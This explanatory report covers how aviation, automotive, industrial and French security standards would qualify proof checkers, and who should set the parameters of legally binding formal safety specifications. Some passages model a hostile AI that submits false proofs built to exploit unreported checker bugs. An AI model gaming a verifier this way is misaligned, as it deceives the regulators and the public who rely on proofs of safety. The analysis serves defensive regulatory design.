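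This procedure is slow compared with how often proof checkers change. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that searches software for violations of its specification, lists DO-330 qualification as the most significant certification work remaining. Each release that changes what the tool can do might need to be qualified again. Lean's developers released fixes for soundness bugs on four dates between 22 July and 14 September 2026. A regulator that took months to qualify each version would have been certifying proofs with a kernel publicly known to be faulty, but accepting every update immediately would have defeated most of the purpose of qualification.

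### What the formal methods supplement adds

DO-333 lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with proofs. It defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model, and requires the analysis to be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it may be false. The applicant has to justify to the authority, early in the project and normally in the certification plan, that the analysis is sound. The organisers of a 2015 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, warned that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well.

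Cofer points out that the requirement applies to the method, not the tool, and that the usual evidence is peer-reviewed papers. Lean's logic would pass easily, but DO-333 leaves faults in Lean's kernel to tool qualification under DO-330. A checker could therefore satisfy DO-333 completely while accepting a proof of False, and the authority would depend on DO-330 to catch the problem.

The supplement also covers how the formal statement relates to the original requirement and how the proved program relates to the code that runs. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the rules in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010) while helping to draft them. If engineers translate an ordinary requirement into formal notation, someone must show by review or analysis that the formal version is conservative, meaning that whatever satisfies it also satisfies the original. Engineers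 must also verify every assumption behind the proof. If the proof concerns source code, they must show that the compiler preserved the proved property in the executable code. Pothon and Ochem suggest running the integration tests twice, once with the formal conditions checked as the program runs and once without, and comparing the results.

Another rule covers missing requirements. When engineers test software, they measure how much of the code the tests exercise, and unexercised code may reveal a missing requirement. A proof gives no such clue, so engineers must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. On the grid, this would have exposed the flaw in a specification that mentioned only frequency, because the specification gave no conditions for one output, the command to disconnect a city. The rule would not show whether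 conditions added later were sensible.

Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main way of verifying the compiled program. However, Pothon and Ochem say that the published supplement allows formal analysis to meet every objective for the compiled program except those that show it is compatible with its hardware. They also say that the industry still has little experience of replacing tests with proofs.

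### Formal tools that have been through the procedure

According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus replaced unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code separately, with formal proofs for some critical software, beginning with programs for the A400M, A380 and A350. One of its tools was Alt-Ergo, an automatic prover that decides whether logical formulas are true. Airbus used it with the code analyser Frama-C to verify C code for pre-flight inspection on the A350.

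*Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes how Alt-Ergo qualified. To prepare the evidence, staff at the French research institute Inria wrote a 65-page description of the relevant modules and the rules of inference that each one applies, then derived precise requirements from it. They switched off every feature outside the description, modified the program to record which requirements it was exercising, and ran about 600 tests. The work took two or three person-months. The qualification covered only version 0.94, and any later version would need the whole process again. The process also produced a complete review of the code, which led to some improvements.

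Two or three months is short by the standards of aircraft development, but Alt-Ergo was an easy case. It had about 10,000 lines of code, a structure close to its mathematical description, and a core that its developers had proved correct in Coq. The major provers of the same kind have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of heavily optimised code, and Tinelli calls the traditional process infeasible for them.

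Because formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, NASA paid for two trials between 2014 and 2016, with encouragement from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both simulated the procedure, so no authority had to rely on the results. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the first, in which the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa prepared a qualification package for Kind 2, a model checker. A model checker is a program that tries to establish that every possible behaviour of a design satisfies a property. In the second, according to NASA, Kestrel Technology worked with Honeywell and another firm on Java PathFinder, also a model checker, and CodeHawk, which analyses programs without running them. The final report, *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, also covers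 threats to soundness in three categories of tool and the risks of using tools in chains, where one tool's output is the next one's input.

Rockwell Collins's trial is more relevant to a proof requirement because it tested an alternative to qualifying the complicated tool. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, had Kind 2 produce a certificate with each positive answer, and concluded that it was feasible for an applicant to qualify the program that checks the certificates instead of Kind 2 itself. DO-330 already has guidance on using a qualified tool to verify an unqualified one. The scheme closely resembles the proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend.

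Tinelli, who worked on the trial, explains what the certificate contains. To show that a design always satisfies a property P, Kind 2 finds a number k and a stronger property φ such that:

1. φ implies P;
2. φ holds in the first k steps of any run;
3. whenever φ holds for k steps in a row, it holds at the next step.

It follows that φ, and therefore P, always holds. For the grid, P might be that the frequency stays within its limits, and φ might be P plus the condition that the batteries hold enough charge to cover the loss of a power station. Finding φ is the hard part. A separate prover then confirms the three conditions and writes its own detailed proof, which goes to a small checker of about 3,500 lines of C++.

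Tinelli counts nine things that users must trust in an ordinary model checker, including its algorithms, libraries and compiler, but five in one that produces certificates. Users of either must trust that the model and the property accurately describe the real system. In Tinelli's preliminary results, most small examples took less time to check than to prove, but the three hardest took longer. The worst took 3,342 seconds to prove and 10,628 to check, because the second prover had to do substantial reasoning to confirm the conditions. A fully detailed proof avoids that reasoning but is much longer.

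### What level should a proof checker have?

A proof checker adds nothing to the software that runs on the grid, so it can miss an error but cannot insert one, which rules out criterion 1. If the company uses the checker's result only to avoid rereading the proof, criterion 3 applies and the checker is TQL-5. If the company also uses the result to justify skipping tests of the controller, criterion 2 applies, and the checker is TQL-4 for software at levels A and B and TQL-5 below that. Even the most critical AI system would therefore need a checker qualified only to TQL-4, the second-lowest level, or perhaps TQL-5, the lowest.

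There is a good reason for this leniency in aviation. A missed error does harm only if there was an error to miss and every other check missed it too. Let d be the chance that a submitted controller is unsafe, m the chance that the checker accepts its faulty proof, and t the chance that all the other checks fail to notice. If these are independent, the chance of approving an unsafe controller is

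d × m × t.

With invented figures of 1 in 100 for d, 1 in 1,000 for m and 1 in 10 for t, the product is 1 in a million. A low d does not reduce the risk from a faulty code generator, because the generator can make a safe design unsafe.

Under a proof requirement, both m and t could be much larger. If the proof is the main evidence and no other serious check follows, t is close to 1 and the risk rises to 1 in 100,000. The larger change is to m, because the figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to honest mistakes, which are unlikely to coincide with the checker's rare bugs. An AI that searches for a way past the checker will submit whichever false proof works, so m becomes the chance that the checker contains any flaw the AI can find. If that were 1 in 10, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the original figure. In hindsight, m was 1 for Lean's official kernel in early July 2026, because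 it contained such a flaw.

TQL-5 does little to guard against a proof constructed to exploit a bug in the checker. Pothon describes its aim as showing that the tool meets its operational requirements "under normal operational conditions", and such a proof is not a normal condition. DO-330 includes tests of how a tool responds to abnormal inputs, but these are part of the developer's work, which TQL-5 leaves out. Pothon also describes how a TQL-5 tool can rise to TQL-4 based on its service history, but a good history doesn't help much either, since Lean had an excellent one until people began using AI models to attack it.

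DO-330's guidance on verifying the output of an unqualified tool fits the problem better. According to Pothon, it covers whether the qualified tool checks everything it needs to, whether its users have set it up correctly, whether a single error could affect both tools, and whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the qualified one. Preventing interference would require a sandbox or a separate computer, which would have blocked the first of Lean's July bugs. A shared error would be a concern if Claude wrote a proof and con-leche checked it, because Claude also wrote con-leche.

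One argument for TQL-1 is that when the checker's acceptance is enough to let a system run, wrongly accepting a proof has the same effect as inserting an error, because an unsafe controller ends up running on the grid. *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems* (Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues, 2007) quotes the older DO-178B, which defines a tool as a program that helps people develop, test, analyse, produce or modify another program. In Tegmark and Omohundro's version, the checker would sit inside a graphics processor and block unproved code, so it would be part of the operating equipment rather than a tool in this sense. By analogy, the regulator should treat it like flight software, at level A if the worst failure is catastrophic.

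TQL-1 would also cover some of the code that contained Lean's bugs. It requires the tool's developers to identify external components, such as memory routines, and to test the interface to each one and every function that the tool uses. Two of the August faults were in such components. Ordinary tests might well have missed both faults, since they appeared only in unusual conditions, but the developers would have had to include both components in the qualification.

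The standard objection to strict rules is that they would drive people away from formal methods. Kornecki and colleagues asked the industry about qualifying development tools, which at the time had to meet the same objectives as flight software. They found qualification technically difficult and "hardly acceptable from the business perspective", and could identify only a few tools that had achieved it. Cofer worried in 2015 that "raising the bar" for formal tools would discourage their use, which would reduce safety if engineers went back to weaker methods. Pothon stresses that TQL-4 was not meant to keep proof tools out. An applicant who lacks the evidence for TQL-4 can still use the tool at TQL-5, provided the applicant still performs all the other checks.

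This reply is strong for aviation but much weaker for a proof requirement. An aircraft maker that finds a prover too expensive to qualify can return to testing, but a developer under a proof requirement could not. Every developer would need a checker, so many companies could share the cost of one thorough qualification. For that to work, the regulator would have to accept a checker for a whole class of uses, with each project showing that it stayed within the conditions, and aviation does not work that way. Qualification should also cost less than the history suggests, because the tools that Kornecki and colleagues studied were large commercial packages, whereas a proof checker can be a few thousand lines long.

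A better objection to TQL-1 is that it might require the wrong evidence. Much of what DO-330 requires is plans, records and tests traced to requirements, and Cofer saw "clearly a mismatch" between this and the right way to gain confidence in formal tools. None of it resembles paying experts with strong AI models to attack the checker, which is how most of Lean's 2026 bugs were found. Independently written checkers also add confidence, according to *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a project carried out in Lean. In aviation, though, Cofer says that if two tools were run against each other, at least one of them would "probably" still need qualification.

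EASA allows formal methods in the development of a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4, if the tool's qualification plan explains how they meet the objectives. The proof that con-leche never accepts False could therefore count towards its qualification. But DO-330 requires only TQL-5, the lowest level, for a tool that could at worst miss an error in the tool being qualified, and criterion 2 does not apply. If a regulator demanded TQL-1 for con-leche, the Lean kernel that checked its proof would still need only TQL-5, even though the case for con-leche would depend largely on that kernel.

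A regulator that borrowed from aviation would not have to accept these outcomes, because the table of criteria and levels belongs to DO-178C. DO-330 was written for use in other industries as well, and each is supposed to define its own criteria before applying it. (The next section covers the classes in car and industrial standards.) An AI regulator could add a criterion for any tool whose acceptance of a proof is enough to let a system operate, assign it TQL-1, and extend the same level to whatever checked that tool. It could then require people and AI models with no stake in the result to attack the checker, and to do so again whenever the checker or the models available to attackers changed substantially. If the proof supplements full testing and review, TQL-4 with a current list of known problems seems sufficient for the checker.

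## How car, industrial and security standards treat tools

The car and industrial standards for deciding how far to trust software tools rate a proof checker differently than aviation standards do. The French security agency has written rules for accepting proofs from one proof assistant.

### Cars: would anyone notice the error?

ISO 26262 is the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) describes the two scales engineers use to rate each tool under part 8. Tool impact is TI2 if the tool can introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it can do neither. Tool error detection is the engineers' confidence that they would prevent or catch the tool's mistakes, rated as high (TD1), medium (TD2), or low or unknown (TD3).

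The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool's level matches its detection rating, from TCL1 to TCL3. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, a company must qualify TCL2 and TCL3 tools but need not qualify TCL1 tools. Bagnara calls TCL1 "low confidence", meaning that little confidence in the tool is required, while Siemens calls it high confidence, meaning that engineers already have enough.

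ISO 26262 puts a proof checker in the same tool impact class as a code generator, TI2, because the class covers tools that can miss errors as well as tools that can introduce them. Aviation standards have looser requirements for tools that can only miss errors. If nobody would notice the checker accepting a false proof, its error detection class is TD3, which puts it at TCL3, the strictest tool confidence level.

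The standard offers four ways to qualify a tool:

- **Confidence from use:** the tool has a good record in earlier projects.
- **Evaluation of the development process:** someone examines how the tool's developers work.
- **Validation:** the user tests the tool against its specification, in the environment and configuration that the project will use.
- **Development to a safety standard:** the tool's developers treat it as a safety product in its own right.

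For a TCL3 tool used on the two most critical classes of car function, the standard highly recommends validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard. It only recommends the other two methods. A correctness proof like con-leche's would probably fit best under development to a safety standard, because such standards recognise formal proof as a technique.

A company could run every proof through a second, independently written checker. If it persuaded its reviewers that the second checker would almost certainly catch the first one's mistakes, the rating would drop to TD1 and neither checker would need qualification. This exemption seems too generous, given that the false Collatz proof passed two Lean checkers that had unrelated bugs.

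The company using the tool is responsible for qualifying it, and an independent party reviews the result. Bagnara therefore calls "certified tools" a marketing hoax that expert witnesses would demolish in court. LDRA's *Clarifying and fulfilling test tool qualification requirements*, by contrast, argues that a tool can gain approval for suppliers in general under the industrial standard IEC 61508 and those derived from it, including ISO 26262. LDRA's reason is that these standards apply to suppliers of parts as well as to makers of whole products. Bagnara and LDRA both have tools to sell. LDRA's reading would allow the shared approval that aviation rules out, though each developer would still have to show that it had used the tool as approved.

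### Industry: three classes of tool

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, so it is a more natural model for the grid controller. In *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions, EL-Sayed (2024) explains the standard's three classes of off-line tool, which engineers use during development. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, contributes nothing to the running code. A T2 tool helps to test or verify the design or the code, so it can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can end up in the running code.

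A proof checker is a T2 tool. For T1 tools, the developer only has to justify the choice of tool. For T2 and T3 tools, the developer must also have documentation of the tool's behaviour, assess how it could fail and take measures against those failures. Only a T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification, so the standard does not require this evidence for a proof checker, even if the whole safety case depends on it.

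EL-Sayed criticises the standard for not making the requirements for T2 and T3 tools stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises from 1 to 4, where 4 is for the most critical functions. LDRA complains that the standard doesn't explain which measures against tool failure are appropriate. A checklist for assessors from the British scheme CASS (2023) suggests some that also make sense for proof checkers: keeping a list of known bugs and ways to avoid them, restricting which features people use, checking the tool's output, and using different tools for the same purpose.

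| Standard and likely rating of a proof checker | Question behind the rating | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (DO-178C): TQL-4 or TQL-5 | Can the tool insert an error or only miss one, and which other checks does it replace? | Tests against the project's requirements; at TQL-4, also evidence from the tool's developers | The aviation authority, for each project |
| Cars (ISO 26262): TCL3 | Can the tool cause or miss an error, and would anyone notice? | For the most critical functions, preferably validation or development to a safety standard | The tool's user, with an independent review |
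| Industry (IEC 61508): T2 | Can the tool put an error into the code or only fail to reveal one? | Documentation, an analysis of possible failures and measures against them | The product's developer, subject to an assessor's review |

The car and industrial standards are both being revised. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition of its software part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* says the new edition is expected in early 2027. The 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* also remains current. The international ballot on the new draft of part 8, which still covers confidence in software tools, opened on 14 October 2026 and runs for 12 weeks.

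The new IEC 61508 will treat proof checkers more strictly if it keeps the scheme that EL-Sayed described in 2024. Engineers would assign each tool one of four levels based on its possible impact, the importance of the safety function and the chance of detecting the tool's errors. A checker used alone on the most critical function would be at level 3, where verifying the tool against its specification is highly recommended. If engineers could detect its errors directly from its input and output, for instance with a second checker, it would drop to level 1.

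IEC's 2024 technical specification on mathematical and logical techniques lists points in software development where a formal proof is possible, such as between a design and its code. According to a note in the specification, such a proof may be too complex for an assessor to check reliably. A proof checker solves that problem, but the assessor then has to rely on the checker, which the 2010 edition barely covers.

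### How much does past use prove?

Confidence from use has a statistical basis. Suppose that software fails at random, on average once every *a* hours. The chance that it fails at least once in *t* hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/a).

EL-Sayed takes *a* to be a million hours for SIL 1, the least demanding level. To be 95% confident that the software is at least that reliable, an engineer sets P to 0.95 and solves for *t*, which gives about 3 million hours without a failure. For 99% confidence, *t* is 4.6 million hours. Each higher SIL multiplies these figures by ten, so SIL 4 would need about 3 billion hours for 95% confidence. One copy of the software would take about 340,000 years to run that long, but a million copies could do it in about four months.

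The same reasoning works for a checker if we count proofs instead of hours. After a million proofs with no false acceptance, an engineer could be 95% confident that the checker wrongly accepts at most about three proofs in a million. But this holds only if future proofs resemble past ones. Nearly all past proofs came from people trying to prove true statements, whereas a hostile AI would look for the rare input that exposes a bug. Even an error rate of one in a trillion on ordinary proofs would not protect against an AI that could find the one bad case by reading the checker's source code.

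A proof checker's record may also understate its errors, because if it accepts a flawed proof of a true theorem, probably nobody will find out. A compiler's mistake, by contrast, may crash the program and lead someone to investigate.

A careful assessor could reject this kind of evidence under the existing standards. LDRA explains that proof in use applies only where people have used the tool for the same purpose in similar circumstances, and that standards generally do not permit it for the most critical applications. CASS calls for a history of use in similar environments and applications, and for more testing if that history belongs to an earlier version. In practice, assessors can accept weaker evidence. EL-Sayed gives a sample SIL 2 assessment in which a compiler is accepted because it is "highly regarded in the industry" and its users have succeeded with it on many projects.

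Past attacks on a checker would be more informative than past use. If skilled people with strong AI models had tried for months to make it accept a false statement and failed, that would be evidence about how it handles hostile proofs. The formula would not apply to this evidence, because attacks are not random samples, and the evidence would become weaker whenever a more capable model became available.

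### The French rules for Coq

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. It has seven assurance levels, and the highest requires a formally verified design. In France, developers have used Coq (now called Rocq) for the formal work. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, and the research institute Inria therefore wrote *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria Evaluations* (2021, first issued in 2020), a rare official guide to accepting machine-checked proofs as evidence.

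Developers may use only the logical axioms in Coq's standard library, and must list them. They may not use `admit`, a command that skips a proof, or switch off any of the kernel's checks. They also may not use features that Coq's manual calls experimental, or the option `-type-in-type`, which makes Coq's logic inconsistent and so allows a proof of False without a bug in Coq.

Other rules cover assumptions about the product's surroundings, which ANSSI calls hypotheses. A developer of a grid controller might assume in one file that the largest power station never produces more than 900 megawatts, and in another that it always produces at least 1,000. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including that the controller is safe, and any kernel would accept the proof. ANSSI therefore requires developers to give at least one model in which all their hypotheses hold. The model can be trivial.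 In ANSSI's example, the hypotheses describe a system of access permissions, and whole numbers satisfy them if merging two permissions means taking the larger number. Such a model shows that the hypotheses do not contradict each other, but they could still be false of every real system.

A definition that nothing satisfies causes a similar problem. If a developer's definition of "permitted pattern of demand" accidentally excluded every pattern, the claim that the controller is safe under all permitted patterns would be trivially true. Developers must prove that each type they define has at least one member, or justify in depth why they have not.

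Many of the remaining rules make the formal statements easier to read. Developers must use parentheses where the order of operations could be unclear, avoid reusing names from the standard library, and state the type of everything they define. They must also justify implicit coercions, which are conversions that Coq inserts without showing them, such as treating the number 0 as "false".

The evaluator then has to:

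- confirm that no known critical bug affects the version of Coq or the features used;
- recheck all the compiled files, including libraries, with a separate program called `coqchk`, and fail the relevant part of the evaluation if it finds an inconsistency;
- have Coq list every unproved assumption behind the main theorems;
- make Coq display the hidden conversions;
- review outside libraries, and any plugin code that Coq loads.

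The last step deals partly with deception, because a malicious plugin could make the kernel accept an invalid proof. The French certification body also keeps a record of outside libraries that developers may use, sometimes with restrictions. If an evaluator reviews a whole library, later evaluations can rely on that review. This is close to accrediting a component for general use.

If these rules had been applied to Lean, the list of assumptions would have exposed the false Fermat proof of 2026, and the check for known bugs would have ruled out the outdated version of nanoda that accepted the false Collatz proof. But the rules offer little defence against a kernel bug that nobody has reported. `coqchk` comes with Coq, so it is less independent than a checker written by a different team. ANSSI says its development rules guard against "inadvertent inconsistencies".

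The rules would also need changing for very long proofs. ANSSI wants developers to organise proof scripts so that people can review them, and suggests splitting any longer than about 100 lines. An AI might produce millions of lines that nobody will read. A regulator could drop the readability rules for the proof and keep them for the definitions and the theorem, which people have to understand however long the proof is.

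### What an AI regulator could borrow

The requirement to state a tool's intended use suits proof checkers well. One option can make Coq unsound, so approving "Coq" or "Lean" without specifying a configuration would mean little. Bagnara makes the same point about programs that analyse C code. The 1999 C standard leaves 112 choices to the compiler, which allows more than 2¹¹² variants of the language, and changing one compiler option can lead the analyser to examine the wrong code. Approval of a proof checker should name the logic, permitted axioms, options, exact version and hardware.

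Records of tool versions and known problems are also useful and easy to keep. CASS expects developers to be able to reconstruct any past configuration, including the tools. A regulator would need the same ability to work out which proofs a faulty checker had accepted. But lists of known problems depend on people reporting what they find, and ANSSI describes Coq's list of critical bugs as partial.

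The car and industrial standards mostly assume that tools fail by accident. The scope of the new IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), says that the series sets no binding requirements for malevolent action outside the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to separate security standards. IEC's 2025 draft also left AI to outside guidance. A regulator that copied only the tool classes would not cover deliberate attack, which is the main threat to a proof checker.

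These standards are also a poor fit because they change slowly. About 17 years will separate the second and third editions of IEC 61508. Approving a new version of a tool is a separate process from revising a standard, but it can be slow too, because IEC 61508 requires every new version to be qualified. CASS allows evidence from the old version to count if the new one is unlikely to contain new faults, but warns against assuming this for complex tools such as compilers.

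Proof checkers may allow a faster procedure. Many soundness fixes add a check that the kernel lacked. If the regulator's engineers can confirm that a change only makes the kernel reject more, the change cannot cause a new false acceptance, and the only remaining risk is that it rejects valid proofs. They can test for that by running the new version on a large archive of accepted proofs, much as CASS suggests testing a new compiler by rebuilding an earlier product and comparing the results. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in under two minutes, so the regulator could approve such a fix on the day it appeared and reserve the full procedure for changes that let the kernel accept something new.

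## Who writes a legally binding formal specification

Engineers agree on what a proof checker should do but not on what a safety specification should contain. Somebody has to turn a phrase in a statute into a formula, and several of the choices this requires are political.

Legislators often word safety requirements vaguely on purpose. US vehicle safety law aims to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and it requires the Department of Transportation to write standards in objective terms. Nobody can prove a theorem about "unreasonable risk" until someone has decided which harm counts, which quantities measure it, how bad a situation the system must withstand and which exceptions apply.

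### A formula for following distance

Self-driving cars provide a well-documented example. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is their interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They want a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They rule out absolute safety because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

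One of their starting rules is "Do not hit someone from behind." The obvious formal version blames the rear car for every such collision, but it gives the wrong answer when the front car rolls backwards down a hill. For the simplest case they therefore assume that cars never reverse. They then describe the worst situation the rear car must survive. The front car brakes hard, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes to a stop. The smallest safe gap is

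d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2h

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most h. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

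Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second. It covers 31 metres before braking, and the front car stops in about 56. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 128 metres to stop, so the safe gap is about 103 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 85 metres, and the safe gap is about 60.

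A proof checker would accept both results, but the choice between them affects how many people can use the road and how badly some might be hurt. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, one lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour under the first rule and about 1,660 under the second. But if a car keeps a 60-metre gap and can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 65 km/h. These consequences can be calculated, but mathematics cannot determine which are acceptable.

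Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for h. A higher value covers more of what real drivers do, but makes the car drive more cautiously. With no limit on h, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which in this example means a gap of 159 metres. They argue that regulation should set such values, perhaps with different ones for human drivers, rain and ice.

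Their safety proof works by induction. The cars start with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car makes the prescribed response, which prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The argument fails if the front car brakes harder than h.

Later formal work on two cars in a single lane brought out further assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching each other. It analyses forward and reverse driving in isolation, assuming that a car must stop completely before switching between them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds a "no comet" assumption to limit the scenario, and notes that it corresponds to no explicit RSS principle.

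### Who should choose the numbers

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineers' professional association IEEE, addresses what a car may assume about other road users. It lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider in a set of scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a driver passing a pedestrian. Drivers rely on what is reasonably foreseeable, and do not usually plan for the pedestrian to leap sideways into the road.

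The standard leaves the numerical values open. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) had to derive their own bounds using the standard's method, and IEEE (2024) later published a guide to choosing and validating values. Developers therefore still decide how hard to assume the car ahead might brake, unless a regulator intervenes. When the standard came out, IEEE (2022) thanked a departing chair from Intel, which owned Mobileye; the acting chair came from Waymo and the secretary from Uber. Such companies have much of the expertise but also benefit from convenient assumptions.

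A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, the US Congress itself required a 90% cut in two pollutants from new cars by 1975. The industry missed the deadline, and Congress later moved it. A parliament could similarly set the acceptable failure rate for the grid controller and decide whether it may cut off one city to save the rest of the country. Voting on sensor delays would waste the parliament's time, and the parliament would be slow to correct mistakes.

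An agency is better suited to choosing most of the parameters. The Swiss Federal Chancellery has already done this for electronic voting. US agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down a rule that lacks a reasoned basis. An agency needs staff who can read formal specifications, though, and governments have not always been willing to create new bodies for AI. (California dropped a proposed standards commission.)

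Standards bodies can draw on engineers from many companies and countries, which makes them useful for drafting definitions and notation, but they have a weaker claim to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

The developer knows the system best but has an incentive to choose a specification that its system already meets. Existing law gives developers much of the power to decide what counts as safe enough. The EU AI Act requires that the risk remaining after safety measures be "judged to be acceptable" but sets no numerical limit, and in practice the developer usually makes that judgement first. Under a proof requirement, developers should be able to propose parameters for their own equipment, such as how fast a battery responds, but the agency should have to approve them.

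### When private bodies write law

The EU has a system for giving private standards legal force. Legislation sets out broad "essential requirements", and the European Commission asks a standards organisation to write the technical details. The main ones are CEN and CENELEC, both private. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products meeting the standard also meet the corresponding legal requirements (the "presumption of conformity"). The law calls such standards "harmonised standards".

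In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard was part of EU law and that the court could interpret it. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission published a reference to it. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*, the dispute began when an Irish builder spent €1.6 million repairing a cracked building after using poor material under a floor. The builder sued the company that had quarried the material. Their contract required stone that met the standard.

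The Court of Justice also limited those effects by holding that the presumption of conformity only gives a product access to the market. The Irish court could use its own rules of evidence to decide the contract dispute, and did not have to presume that stone meeting the standard was fit for its purpose. By the same reasoning, a company whose grid controller satisfied an EU formula could sell it across the Union and still lose a contract case after a blackout.

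In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court considered a request for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the ruling obliges authorities to publish such standards without waiting for a request, but calls its reach "somewhat ambiguous". For a formal specification, publication would have to include every imported definition, because the public can learn very little from a one-line safety theorem if they have to pay for the file that defines "safe".

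US agencies can make a private standard binding by citing it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Federal rules limit the citation to a particular edition, so later revisions have no legal force until the agency adopts them. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that Public.Resource.Org, the campaign group in the EU case, could post incorporated standards online for non-commercial use.

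The US Constitution also limits how much power a law can give a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telecommunications fund because the company remained subordinate to the FCC. An agency could therefore adopt an IEEE formula, but a law that let IEEE change the formula without the agency's approval would be open to challenge.

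Limiting the law to one edition is especially important for a formal specification, because it will usually rely on definitions from shared libraries. A specification in Lean might take its definition of probability from Mathlib, which contributors revise constantly. If the law referred to the latest version, those contributors could change a legal duty without realising it.

### The EU's AI standards in 2026

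The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which have been slow to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one in July. It covers quality management, including how a company documents and controls its development work. It became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company could follow such a standard without learning how much risk the law accepts. The more relevant standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists late standards as one reason compliance had been more burdensome than expected.

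CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a faster procedure, in which a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the final vote and the committee deals with comments in the next version. The two organisations call this exceptional and temporary. It would be a bad procedure for a formal specification, because if a commenter pointed out a missing exception, the exception would still be missing when the formula became law. Developers would then spend the following months proving compliance with a rule that its authors knew was wrong.

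Nobody in this system has clear authority to choose a risk threshold that the legislation leaves open. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, the European Commission said it checks whether a standard matches the law but cannot interfere with the technical content. Under its checklist, standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. Putting a number on "acceptable" would remove an arbitrary choice, but it would also interpret the law. The Ombudsman had already observed, in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, that the private bodies writing the standards would have to make "broader discretionary choices". The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", but in February it had no plans to do so.

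In its review, the Commission rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement, partly because "risk" meant different things in the standard and the Act. A formal specification could use the same variable name for both meanings, and a proof checker would not detect the mismatch.

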